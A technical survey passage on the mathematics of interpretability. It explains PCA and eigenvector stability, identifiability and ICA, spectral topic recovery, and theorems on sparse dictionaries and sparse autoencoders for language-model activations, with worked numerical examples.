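Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table $X$ with $n$ rows, one per token position, and $d$ columns, one per entry of the activation. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$$

The variance of the activations along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$. The first principal component is the unit vector with the largest variance, and each later component has the largest variance among unit vectors perpendicular to the earlier ones. These vectors are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which satisfy $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along $v$.

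For example, the activations (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1) average to zero. Each entry has variance 5, and their covariance is 3. The covariance matrix has eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 8 and 2, so the first component accounts for 80% of the variance.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same directions without computing $\Sigma$. It factors the table as $X = U S V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $S$ has non-negative singular values on its diagonal. The columns of $V$ are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value divided by $n$. The SVD also works on tables that don't list activations, such as one with a row per token and a column per context, where each singular value links a pattern over tokens to a pattern over contexts. Keeping only the $k$ largest singular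 values gives the closest rank-$k$ approximation in squared error, which is why researchers use both methods for compression.

An eigenvector whose eigenvalue differs from all the others is unique up to sign. But if $v$ and $w$ share an eigenvalue $\lambda$, every nonzero combination of them is also an eigenvector with that eigenvalue, because $\Sigma(av + bw) = \lambda(av + bw)$. The data then determine only the plane that contains $v$ and $w$, and the two axes that the software returns within it are arbitrary.

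### How far noise can turn an eigenvector

A finite sample gives an estimate $\hat\Sigma$ instead of $\Sigma$. The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 bounds the resulting change in the eigenvectors, and Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put it in a convenient form. If $\theta$ is the angle between the $j$-th eigenvectors of the two matrices, then

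$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\; \lambda_j - \lambda_{j+1})}$$

The norm in the numerator is the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector, and the denominator is the gap between $\lambda_j$ and its nearest neighbour.

The proof is short. The estimated eigenvector $\hat v$ satisfies

$$(\Sigma - \lambda_j)\hat v = (\hat\lambda_j - \lambda_j)\hat v - (\hat\Sigma - \Sigma)\hat v$$

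Weyl's inequality bounds the shift in each eigenvalue by the norm of the error, so the right side has length at most $2\lVert\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\rVert$. On the left, $\Sigma - \lambda_j$ sends the part of $\hat v$ along the true eigenvector to zero. The remaining part has length $\sin\theta$, and $\Sigma - \lambda_j$ multiplies that length by at least the gap. Dividing by the gap gives the bound.

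For the subspace that $k$ consecutive eigenvectors span, from the $r$-th to the $s$-th, the bound becomes

$$\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_F \le \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\lVert\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{r-1}-\lambda_r,\; \lambda_s - \lambda_{s+1})}$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the true and estimated subspaces. Eigenvalue gaps inside the block no longer affect the bound. If the block starts at the first eigenvector, the only gap that affects the bound is the one just below the block.

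Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 3.8 and 1 and the error has norm 0.1. For the first eigenvector, the gap is 0.2 and the bound on the sine of the angle error is 2 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 1, which is useless because no sine exceeds 1. For the plane of the first two eigenvectors, the gap is 2.8 and the bound is 2√2 × 0.1 / 2.8, or about 0.10. Every direction in the estimated plane is therefore within about 6 degrees of the true plane.

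The bound is useless here because the first eigenvector really is unstable. An error that lowers the first eigenvalue by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 makes both equal to 3.9. Every direction in the plane is then an eigenvector, including the one at a right angle to the true first eigenvector, although the plane has not moved. Yu and colleagues use a similar example to show that the constants in their theorem are sharp.

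Older versions of the theorem use a gap between true and estimated eigenvalues, so a statistician must first show that this gap stays above zero. The version above uses the eigenvalues of only one matrix. It holds for any two symmetric matrices, so a researcher who has only the sample can swap the true and estimated matrices and put the measured gaps in the denominator. Bounding the size of the error still requires an assumption about sampling, usually that the examples are independent, but tokens from the same document are not independent.

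Individual components of real activations are often hard to determine. If activations have 4,096 entries and the largest eigenvalue is 1, the average gap between neighbouring eigenvalues is at most 1/4,095. At that gap, the bound is informative only if the error norm is below about 0.00012. A few leading components may have much larger gaps, but then the rest have even smaller ones. Blocks of components with a clear gap after them are safer to interpret. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the original theorem concerns subspaces to avoid the problem of repeated eigenvalues.

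### Unique directions that are not concepts

Even with unlimited data, and so no sampling error, a unique eigenvector need not represent a concept. Suppose that sentiment and formality vary independently, each with variance 1, and that the model stores them along unit vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ that are 60 degrees apart. The covariance matrix is $a_1a_1^\top + a_2a_2^\top$, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Its eigenvectors are unique up to sign and point along $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$. The first lies halfway between sentiment and formality, and the second is a contrast between them.

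PCA recovers the concepts if they are uncorrelated, lie in perpendicular directions and have different variances. Researchers can't assume the directions are perpendicular, because a model's output probabilities don't determine the angles between its embeddings. PCA might therefore recover the concepts in one model but not in another with identical outputs.

Squires and Ravikumar provide a general way to work out what the data leave open. They assume that concepts follow some distribution and that a mixing process turns them into an activation. The researcher specifies which concept distributions and which mixing processes are possible. An invertible change to the concepts, such as a rotation, belongs to the set $\mathcal{T}_{\text{concept}}$ if it turns one permitted distribution into another. It belongs to $\mathcal{T}_{\text{mix}}$ if switching to another permitted mixing process can cancel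 its effect. Let $G$ be a group of changes that the researcher considers harmless, such as reordering. The intersection theorem then reads

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{concept}} \cap \mathcal{T}_{\text{mix}} \subseteq G \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the model is identifiable up to } G$$

Any other explanation of the same activations corresponds to a change that lies in both sets. If all such changes are harmless, the explanation is essentially unique.

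The theorem requires two technical conditions. First, all permitted concept distributions must assign zero probability to the same sets of values. Second, every permitted mixing process must apply a continuous one-to-one function and then add the same kind of randomness through a shared noise process, such as Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance. This noise process must not make different distributions identical. The example in the first section with activations u and v violates the second condition because one of its models mixes concepts randomly and the other does not.

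With linear mixing, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{mix}}$ contains every invertible matrix. If the concepts are uncorrelated and have unit variance, a matrix $A$ changes their covariance from the identity to $AA^\top$, which is still the identity only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection. For standard Gaussian concepts, we can't narrow down $A$ any further, because their density depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation or reflection leaves the distribution unchanged.

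Two standard Gaussian concepts stored along (2, 0) and (0, 1) produce activations with variances 4 and 1 and no covariance. Concepts stored along (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71) produce the same distribution, although these directions are 127 degrees apart. PCA returns the axes of the first solution because it only considers perpendicular directions, not because the data fit them better.

### Independent component analysis

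Independence resolves the ambiguity if the concepts are not Gaussian. For example, if two independent concepts are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the data lie at the four corners of a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they lie at (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). The two new coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is non-zero, the other is zero. The full distribution therefore distinguishes the two sets of coordinates, even though their covariances are identical.

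Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this in two steps. It first uses the principal components to rescale the activations to unit variance in every direction, which leaves only a rotation to find. Then it searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, often by making them as unlike a Gaussian as possible. In the example with the square, the average fourth power of a coordinate at an angle $\theta$ to a concept is $1 + \sin^2 2\theta$, which is lowest when the coordinate lines up with a concept. For Gaussian concepts, the average is 3 at every angle, so ICA cannot find the rotation.

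Squires and Ravikumar analyse a version of ICA, adapted from a 1994 theorem by Pierre Comon, in which at most one concept may be Gaussian. They conclude that the concepts are identifiable up to order. The sign of each concept also remains undetermined, because the negative of a concept is just as independent of the others, and so does its scale unless the researcher fixes the variances.

These conditions are hard to meet in language. Concepts in text are often correlated. For example, legal subject matter often occurs with formal style. This form of ICA also requires at least as many activation entries as concepts, which rules out superposition. The mixing must be linear too, because independence alone identifies almost nothing when the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Sparsity can also resolve the rotation ambiguity, without limiting the number of concepts to the number of entries.

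### Topics from pairs and triples of words

The same ambiguity affects the analysis of word counts. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study an artificial corpus in which each document has one of $D$ equally common topics. A topic $p_z$ is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words of the vocabulary, and each word in a document is an independent draw from its topic. The probabilities of all word pairs form the matrix

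$$M_2 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{z} p_z p_z^\top$$

If the topics are linearly independent, the eigenvectors of $M_2$ with non-zero eigenvalues span the same subspace as the topics, but they do not identify the topics within it.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "ball", "vote" and "bank", and that there are three topics. In one corpus, each topic gives a different word a probability of 2/3 and the other two words 1/6 each. In another corpus, each topic excludes a different word and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. In both corpora, two draws from the same document are both "ball" with probability 1/6, and are "ball" then "vote" with probability 1/12. The other words follow the same pattern, so the two corpora have the same $M_2$. Triples distinguish them, because three draws from a document include all three words with probability 1/9 in the first corpus and never in the second.

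When the topics are linearly independent, the probabilities of word triples have a unique decomposition, up to order, whose factors are the topics. If there are more topics than words in the vocabulary, the topics cannot be linearly independent, but the method can treat pairs of words as single units. For topics drawn at random, documents of five words are then enough for up to $K(K+1)/2$ topics, where $K$ is the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 32 words therefore allows up to 528 topics.

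The spectral route needs a lot of data. As in the Davis–Kahan theorem, the method works only when the sampling error is small compared with the relevant eigenvalues. With $D$ topics, most of these are of order $1/(DK)$. If each of $N$ samples contributes one pair of words, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{KN}$. Requiring the error to be smaller gives

$$N \gtrsim D^2K$$

so doubling the number of topics quadruples the sample needed just to find their subspace. A learner that makes the best possible use of the corpus needs a number of tokens that grows only in proportion to $DK$. One-layer transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained to predict the next word followed this slower growth. They compare only how the requirements grow with the number of topics, because the two calculations count samples differently and take different mathematical limits. A transformer may therefore learn to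 use topics from a corpus that is too small for this spectral method to recover them.

### Spectral structure in the theory of trained models

Some theorems give reasons to expect a trained model to have spectral structure of its own. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) start from a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average from its entries and call the result the data-sparsity matrix.

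For example, suppose the vocabulary is "dog", "cat", "oak" and "fern", one context allows either animal, and another allows either plant. The centred columns are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The matrix has one non-zero singular value, and its pattern over tokens separates animals from plants.

If the SVD of the centred table is $USV^\top$, the theory predicts that the unembeddings approach the rows of $US^{1/2}R$ in direction and the embeddings approach the columns of $R^\top S^{1/2}V^\top$, where $R$ is an arbitrary rotation or reflection. This determines the vectors far more tightly than the probabilities alone do, because of a small penalty on the squared lengths of all the vectors. The penalty rules out changes that stretch the embeddings in one direction and shrink the unembeddings to compensate, leaving only rotations and reflections. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also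 argue that training learns the components with larger singular values first, by linking their model to earlier results on two-layer linear networks with a squared loss.

These predictions assume a highly idealised setting in which each context has its own freely adjustable embedding, the penalty shrinks to zero, and the embeddings have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. Gemma-2-2B does not meet the last condition, since its embeddings have 2,304 entries and its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. The centred table also only approximates the matrix in the underlying theorem. The two provably agree in symmetric cases, and experiments support the approximation in other cases.

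Zhao and Thrampoulidis call every singular component a concept, but not all components match a human idea. In an artificial dataset of sentences about animals and plants, the first component separated the two groups. The second distinguished mammals from other animals, but for plants it contrasted growth with reproduction. Combinations of signs across several components matched human ideas better, and adding components narrowed a group from animals to mammals and then to cats.

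Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, gives a more general account, in which an encoder learns from the association between an input $X$ and a second variable $A$, such as an image and its label. His examples include next-token prediction. The association defines an operator that takes any function of $A$ and returns its expected value for each input:

$$(Tg)(x) = \mathbb{E}[g(A) \mid X = x]$$

This operator has singular functions, the counterparts of a matrix's singular vectors. Zhai proves that, for many training objectives, a sufficiently expressive encoder trained to the optimum learns the space spanned by the top singular functions. Learning this space is enough for linear probes, but the result does not identify the individual functions or show that a person would recognise them as concepts.

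Superposition adds a complication because the feature directions outnumber the activation entries. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) collect the feature directions as the columns of a matrix $W$. The Gram matrix $W^\top W$ contains the dot products between features, and the frame matrix $WW^\top$ has one row and one column per activation entry. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, because multiplying $W^\top W x = \lambda x$ by $W$ gives $WW^\top(Wx) = \lambda (Wx)$. The frame matrix contains information about the features' overall geometry and does not change when the features are reordered.

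In their example, activations with three entries represent five features. Rock, paper and scissors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. The frame matrix has the eigenvalue 3/2 twice and the eigenvalue 2 once. The spectral decomposition therefore identifies the axis of heads and tails and the plane of rock, paper and scissors, but it can't identify the three directions within that plane because the eigenvalue 3/2 is repeated. PCA has the same limitation if the five features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, because the frame matrix is then the covariance matrix of the activations.

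Ivanov and colleagues also prove that in small artificial models with no spare capacity, every feature lies within a single eigenspace, the set of directions that share an eigenvalue. Features in different eigenspaces do not interfere. This makes eigenspaces natural to study, at least in those models.

### Where concept directions lie in the spectrum

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, looked for concept directions in the spectra of 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 27 concepts defined by word pairs, covering verb forms, grammar, meaning and translation. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the final-layer activations of the paired words to get a direction. Then they measured how much of the direction's squared length lay along each eigenvector of the uncentered covariance matrix of the unembeddings, with a small constant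 added to the diagonal.

The concept directions lay mostly towards the low-variance end. On average across models, the leading eigenvectors had to account for 93% of the variance before they covered half of a concept direction's squared length, compared with 76% for random directions. A summary score, which is negative when a direction lies towards the low-variance end, averaged −0.28 and was negative in all 17 models.

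This result looks stronger than it is because random directions score below zero. A direction scores zero if its squared length is distributed across the eigenvectors in proportion to their variance. But if one of ten eigenvectors has half the variance, a random direction has on average only a tenth of its squared length along it. In these models, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.28. Concepts lay further towards the low-variance end than random directions in 13 of the 17 models, and the average difference in score was 0.08. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

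Subtracting the activations of paired words might itself cancel high-variance components that both words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with SAE features and linear probe weights, and again found negative scores. The choice of baseline matters here too, because in Qwen2.5-3B the probes scored −0.185, barely below the −0.175 of random directions.

Differences between the unembeddings of paired words showed the opposite pattern. In four models, they leaned towards high-variance directions, while differences between random pairs of tokens leaned slightly towards low-variance ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idealised theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, in which embeddings and unembeddings share the same singular directions with the same weights, so a concept should occupy a similar place in both. Real models violate the theorem's assumptions, so this result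 does not contradict it, but the geometry it describes may not hold in those models.

The measurement is only indirect evidence about PCA of activations, because the eigenvectors come from the unembeddings and the activations have their own spectrum. Keeping only the top components is risky in either case. Suppose the first entry of an activation is noise with variance 100, and the second is 1 for past-tense text and −1 for other text, with both kinds of text equally common. The first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance but contains no information about tense, while a probe on the full activation can classify tense perfectly.

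Another experiment by Acharya and colleagues suggests that the variance along a set of directions may be a poor guide to how much information they carry. They trained classifiers to predict the part of speech of English words in eight models, after projecting the activations onto either the top tenth or the bottom tenth of the same unembedding eigenvectors. The top tenth accounted for 26–40% of the variance of the unembeddings and gave accuracies of 55–64%. The bottom tenth accounted for at most 2.6% of the variance and still gave accuracies of 51–63%. The top tenth gave higher accuracy in all but the two Qwen 2.5 models, where the bottom tenth did better. Classifiers trained on the full activations reached 78–86%, so both projections lowered accuracy considerably. Researchers who want to compress activations before looking for a concept can check for this loss by comparing probes trained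 before and after compression.

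## Theorems on sparse decompositions

Principal component analysis cannot return more directions than an activation has entries, and the basic form of ICA has the same limit. Sparse decompositions can return more, provided that each text involves only a few concepts. They start from the equation

$$y = Wz$$

where $y$ now stands for an activation with $d$ entries instead of a token. The columns of the dictionary $W$ are the directions of $m$ concepts, and the code $z$ lists the strength of each concept in one text. The concepts outnumber the entries, so $m$ is larger than $d$, but at most $k$ of the strengths are non-zero.

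### How sparsity picks out one code

The dictionary in the first section had the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) then equals $Wz$ for every code $z = (1-t,\ 1-t,\ t)$, where $t$ can be any number, so infinitely many codes fit it exactly. Only $t = 1$ leaves a single non-zero entry, so if each text involves one concept, the code must be (0, 0, 1).

Whether this works for every code depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. In the example, any two directions are independent and all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. If the spark is above $2k$, two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries each can't produce the same activation. To prove this, suppose two such codes $z$ and $z'$ satisfy $Wz = Wz'$. Then $W(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has between 1 and $2k$ non-zero entries. The corresponding columns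 are therefore linearly dependent, which contradicts the assumption that the spark is above $2k$.

The converse also holds. If some set of $2k$ or fewer columns is dependent, we can move half of the terms in the dependence equation to the other side and get two different codes for one activation. In the example, (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), so uniqueness fails at $k = 2$. Any $d+1$ vectors with $d$ entries are dependent, so uniqueness for all codes requires $k$ to be at most $d/2$.

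Computing the spark of a large dictionary is usually intractable, and a high spark gives no protection against noise. The columns (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are independent, but replacing one with the other changes the activation by only 0.01. The restricted isometry property (RIP) excludes such cases. A dictionary satisfies it at order $s$ with constant $\delta_s$ if

$$(1-\delta_s)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Wz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

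for every $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. At order $2k$, the inequality applies to the difference between two codes. If $\delta_{2k}$ is 0.36, for example, two activations are at least 0.8 times as far apart as their codes, so a little noise in the activation cannot hide a large difference in the code. Random dictionaries very probably have this property once $d$ exceeds a constant times $k\log(m/k)$. A trained model's dictionary is not random, and researchers can only test the property approximately.

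Even a unique code can be hard to find. There are about $10^{442}$ ways to choose 100 concepts from a million, which is too many to try. Basis pursuit instead picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that fit. In the example, this sum is $2|1-t| + |t|$, which is smallest at $t = 1$. Computers can find this code efficiently, and Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that it is the true code if $\delta_{2k}$ is below $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. This condition isn't necessary. If we shorten (1, 1) to unit length, the example's dictionary has $\delta_2 = 0.71$, yet basis pursuit still recovers every code with one concept.

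### Finding the dictionary

These results assume that the researcher knows the dictionary, which is never true for a language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore distinguish recovering a code from recovering the dictionary. Even when the data determine the dictionary, a training algorithm may fail to find it.

Without sparsity, the data cannot determine the dictionary, because $WM$ with the codes $M^{-1}z$ fits equally well for any invertible matrix $M$. Sparsity rules out most choices of $M$, because $M^{-1}z$ usually has more non-zero entries than $z$. In terms of the intersection theorem in the previous section, sparsity shrinks the set of changes that the concept distribution permits. For example, if we replace the directions of "legal" and "formal" by their sum and difference, a text that is legal but not formal needs two directions instead of one. But if legal and formal always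 occur together and with equal strength, the sum alone describes every text, and the data cannot separate the two concepts. Recovering a dictionary therefore requires both sparse codes and data with enough different combinations of concepts.

Even with such data, the loss has many local optima, and training can stop at a poor one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts and found that their failures came mainly from the learned dictionaries.

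### Storing concepts linearly and reading them linearly

Basis pursuit is a nonlinear method, while a probe usually reads a concept with a single dot product. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that $y = Wz$. Linear accessibility means that each concept $i$ has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation is within $\epsilon$ of the concept's strength. If $w_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, the probe's reading is

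$$b_i\cdot y = z_i\,(b_i\cdot w_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i\cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other active concepts. It can be zero even when the directions are not perpendicular. If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover both concepts exactly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's direction. When there are more concepts than vector entries, some interference is unavoidable.

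To show how many dimensions $d$ are enough, Garg and colleagues fill the dictionary with random entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ and use its columns as probes. If every dot product between two columns is below $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active concepts can't shift a reading by more than $\epsilon$. Random columns meet this condition once $d$ is of order $k^2\log m/\epsilon^2$.

They also prove that no cleverer choice of directions and probes could do much better. The matrix of all products $b_i\cdot w_j$ has a rank of at most $d$ and a diagonal close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that such a matrix must have some large off-diagonal entries if its rank is low. Applied to every sufficiently large group of concepts, it implies that each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that at least one probe responds to $2k$ other concepts with a strength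 above $\epsilon/k$. At least $k$ of these responses have the same sign, so a text with those $k$ concepts shifts the reading by more than $\epsilon$. Linear reading therefore needs

$$d \gtrsim \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$$

whereas about $k\log(m/k)$ entries are enough for basis pursuit.

The first section's estimates for a million concepts with 100 active come from these formulas. With natural logarithms and unknown constants set to one, the nonlinear formula gives 100 × 9.21, or about 920 entries, and the linear formula gives (10,000 / 4.61) × 9.21, or about 20,000. But the lower bound is of no use here, because it requires $\epsilon$ to exceed $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$, which is 2.24, while the strengths only range from −1 to 1. The random construction has an explicit constant, but at $\epsilon = 0.5$ it requires about 2.2 million entries, which is more than the number of concepts.

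Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to concepts that are either present or absent, read by a probe with a threshold. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, therefore doesn't avoid the quadratic growth. A standard SAE encoder has this form. The theorem is stated for $k$ below $\sqrt{m}$, but the proof as written only works when $m$ is above $k^2(4k+1)$, or about four million when 100 concepts are active.

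They also show that a concept's direction and its probe can be almost perpendicular. The construction takes two extra vectors $p$ and $q$, nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the directions and probes, and adds a large multiple of $p$ to every concept direction and a large multiple of $q$ to every probe. The products $b_i\cdot w_j$ barely change, so the probes still work, but the concept directions are now all nearly parallel to $p$, and the probes to $q$. This requires long vectors. If every vector has a length of about 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe must nearly match its concept's direction. In an SAE, the encoder weights act as probes and the decoder weights as directions, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

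### The worst text and the typical text

The quadratic requirement comes from the worst combination of concepts, in which all the interference has the same sign. In a typical text, much of it cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active concepts first and then draws all the directions at random. Without noise, every one of the $m$ readings is within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

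$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

This bound grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $k^2$, and all its constants are known. For a million concepts, 100 active, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 15,300 entries. With 4,096 entries, the guarantee covers up to 26 active concepts.

The failures beyond that point are mostly false alarms. When 100 concepts of strength 1 are active in a vector with 4,096 entries, the interference on an inactive concept is approximately Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or 0.16. A threshold at 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations away, so it fails for about one inactive concept in 700. With a million concepts, this produces almost 1,400 false alarms, compared with 100 true detections.

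Vompa compared this kind of Gaussian estimate with simulations of up to 4,096 concepts in up to 512 entries, and the two agreed closely when failures were rare. The simulated directions were random, as in the theorem. In a trained model, related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" tend to occur together and may have similar directions, so their interference would not cancel in the same way.

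### What an SAE recovers at its optimum

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as read the code. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, work out what it learns when it minimises the reconstruction error perfectly. Their concepts are independent, non-negative and equally likely to be active. Their SAE has no bias and no sparsity penalty, and it uses the same weights to encode and decode. If overlapping concept directions form opposite pairs or polygons, one optimal encoder computes

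$$\hat z = \sigma(W^\top y)$$

where $\sigma$ is a sparse activation function such as ReLU. The SAE has learned the right directions, but the code can still be wrong.

In their first example, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The last two concepts nearly cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second concept, which is the strongest in the true code, now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. The reconstruction is still perfect. No other method could recover the true code from this activation either, because a text with the true code (0.5, 0.2, 0) would produce the same activation.

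The paper's second example does show a weakness of the encoder. Three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), which doesn't reproduce the activation. A search over non-negative codes could find (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reproduces the activation exactly but still isn't the true code.

Cui and colleagues prove that these errors vanish under extreme sparsity, when the probability that a concept is active approaches zero. Almost every text with an active concept then has exactly one. They also assume that no two directions have a positive dot product. If only concept $i$ is active, the encoder computes its strength correctly, and every other value is zero or negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. When the SAE has exactly as many features as there are concepts, this solution is also unique up to the order of its features.

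Neither assumption suits language models. Most texts involve many concepts at once, and ruling out positive dot products severely limits superposition, because at most $2d$ non-zero vectors with $d$ entries can meet that condition. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so the theorem allows at most 4,608 concepts, but the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on those activations had 73,728 features.

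For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose changing the loss. At the optimum above, the reconstruction error differs from the error in the code by

$$(z-\hat z)^\top (W^\top W - I)(z-\hat z)$$

In the first example, the reconstruction error is 0 and the squared error in the code is 1.28. Errors in two opposite concepts cancel in the activation, so the usual loss doesn't penalise them. The proposed remedy gives less weight to activation entries that mix many concepts. The paper reports that this made features more interpretable in its experiments. But the remedy can't restore information that the activation has lost, as in the first example.

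### A training algorithm with a recovery theorem

The results of Cui and colleagues describe the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a result about training. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of concept directions with non-negative strengths. The number of concepts can exceed $d$, the number of entries in an activation, but can grow no faster than some power of $d$.

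Each neuron in the SAE computes $\sigma(w\cdot y + b)$, with weights $w$ and bias $b$. During training, the algorithm adjusts the bias to control how often the neuron is active. Suppose a neuron's weights have started to align with a concept, so that the concept adds 1 to $w\cdot y$ when present, while interference usually adds less than 0.3. A bias of −0.5 then keeps the neuron off in most texts without the concept. The texts that still activate it can pull its weights further towards the concept. The algorithm also has to keep the bias from falling so low that the neuron never activates and stops learning.

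Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure, called bias adaptation, recovers all the concept directions when the data follow their model and meet further conditions. The proof relies on the strengths being sparse and the SAE being wide enough to give training a good starting point. They describe bias adaptation as the first SAE training algorithm with a recovery guarantee.

The theorem covers a simplified algorithm, while the experiments used a refined version called Group Bias Adaptation. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this version learned more consistent features across runs than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each code. This consistency is useful in practice, but it doesn't confirm that real activations follow the model the theorem assumes.

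### Optimal dictionaries without a model of the data

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, makes no assumption about how the activations arose. He derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy for the loss

$$\lVert Wz + b - y\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

averaged over the activations. The strengths are non-negative, the directions have length 1, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of using a feature.

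For two features, let $c$ be the cosine similarity of their directions, and let $\mu$ be the average of $z_2$, the strength of feature 2. The main condition is that $-c$ lies within the range spanned by $z_2/\mu - 1$ while feature 1 is off. For example, suppose that feature 2 is either 0 or 1 and is active in a tenth of the data. Then $z_2/\mu - 1$ is −1 when feature 2 is off and 9 when it is on. If the two features are independent, both values occur while feature 1 is off, so the range includes every possible $-c$ and the condition allows any angle between the features.

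Now suppose that feature 1 is active for any text in base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, and feature 2 only for digits in base64. Whenever feature 1 is off, feature 2 is off too, so the only available value is −1. The condition then requires $c = 1$, so both features have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a broad feature and a narrower one that is active only alongside it, unless they share a direction.

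This happens because the loss penalizes the total strength of the active features. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, using both for a digit in base64 adds 2 to the total, while a single feature along their sum adds only 1.41. The dictionary therefore lowers the penalty by giving these digits their own feature and using the broad one only for the remaining base64 text. Researchers have seen this pattern, called feature splitting, as SAEs get larger. Dorrell's result means that feature splitting is poor evidence against hierarchies in the language model, since the SAE's loss would break up a hierarchy even if the model contained one.

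He also studies extremely wide dictionaries. With at least $N(N+1)/2$ features for $N$ activations, the problem becomes convex after a change of variables, and every local optimum is global. The best dictionary then has a separate feature for each distinct direction in the data. A million activations would require about 500 billion features, so the result is a theoretical limit. It still suggests that widening an SAE can keep producing finer categories without ever reaching a natural list of concepts.

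Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied the conditions on their training data and increasingly violated them on less similar data. Researchers could use this to detect when an SAE is being applied to data unlike its training data. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy all of them without containing the model's own concepts.

### Atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that larger SAEs do approach a fixed list of features. They assume that a model's representations are exact sums of $m$ atomic directions, with non-negative strengths and at most $k$ directions active in any text. They also assume that the dictionary satisfies the lower bound in the restricted isometry property (RIP), which keeps different sparse codes distinguishable.

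Their first theorem compares this dictionary with every alternative that describes all the representations exactly. No alternative can have shorter codes, and an alternative of the same size with equally short codes must be the same dictionary in a different order. A smaller dictionary must use codes with at least $2k$ active entries for some texts. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared only dictionaries with the same size and code length.

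The theorem requires that, for every set of $k$ concepts, the combinations of strengths that occur do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional slices. Some concepts contradict each other, so certain sets may never occur. A model with a limited context window also has only finitely many possible inputs, and therefore finitely many combinations of strengths, which always fit into finitely many such slices when $k$ is at least 2. The condition is therefore an idealisation, although a very large set of texts might come close to it for common concepts.

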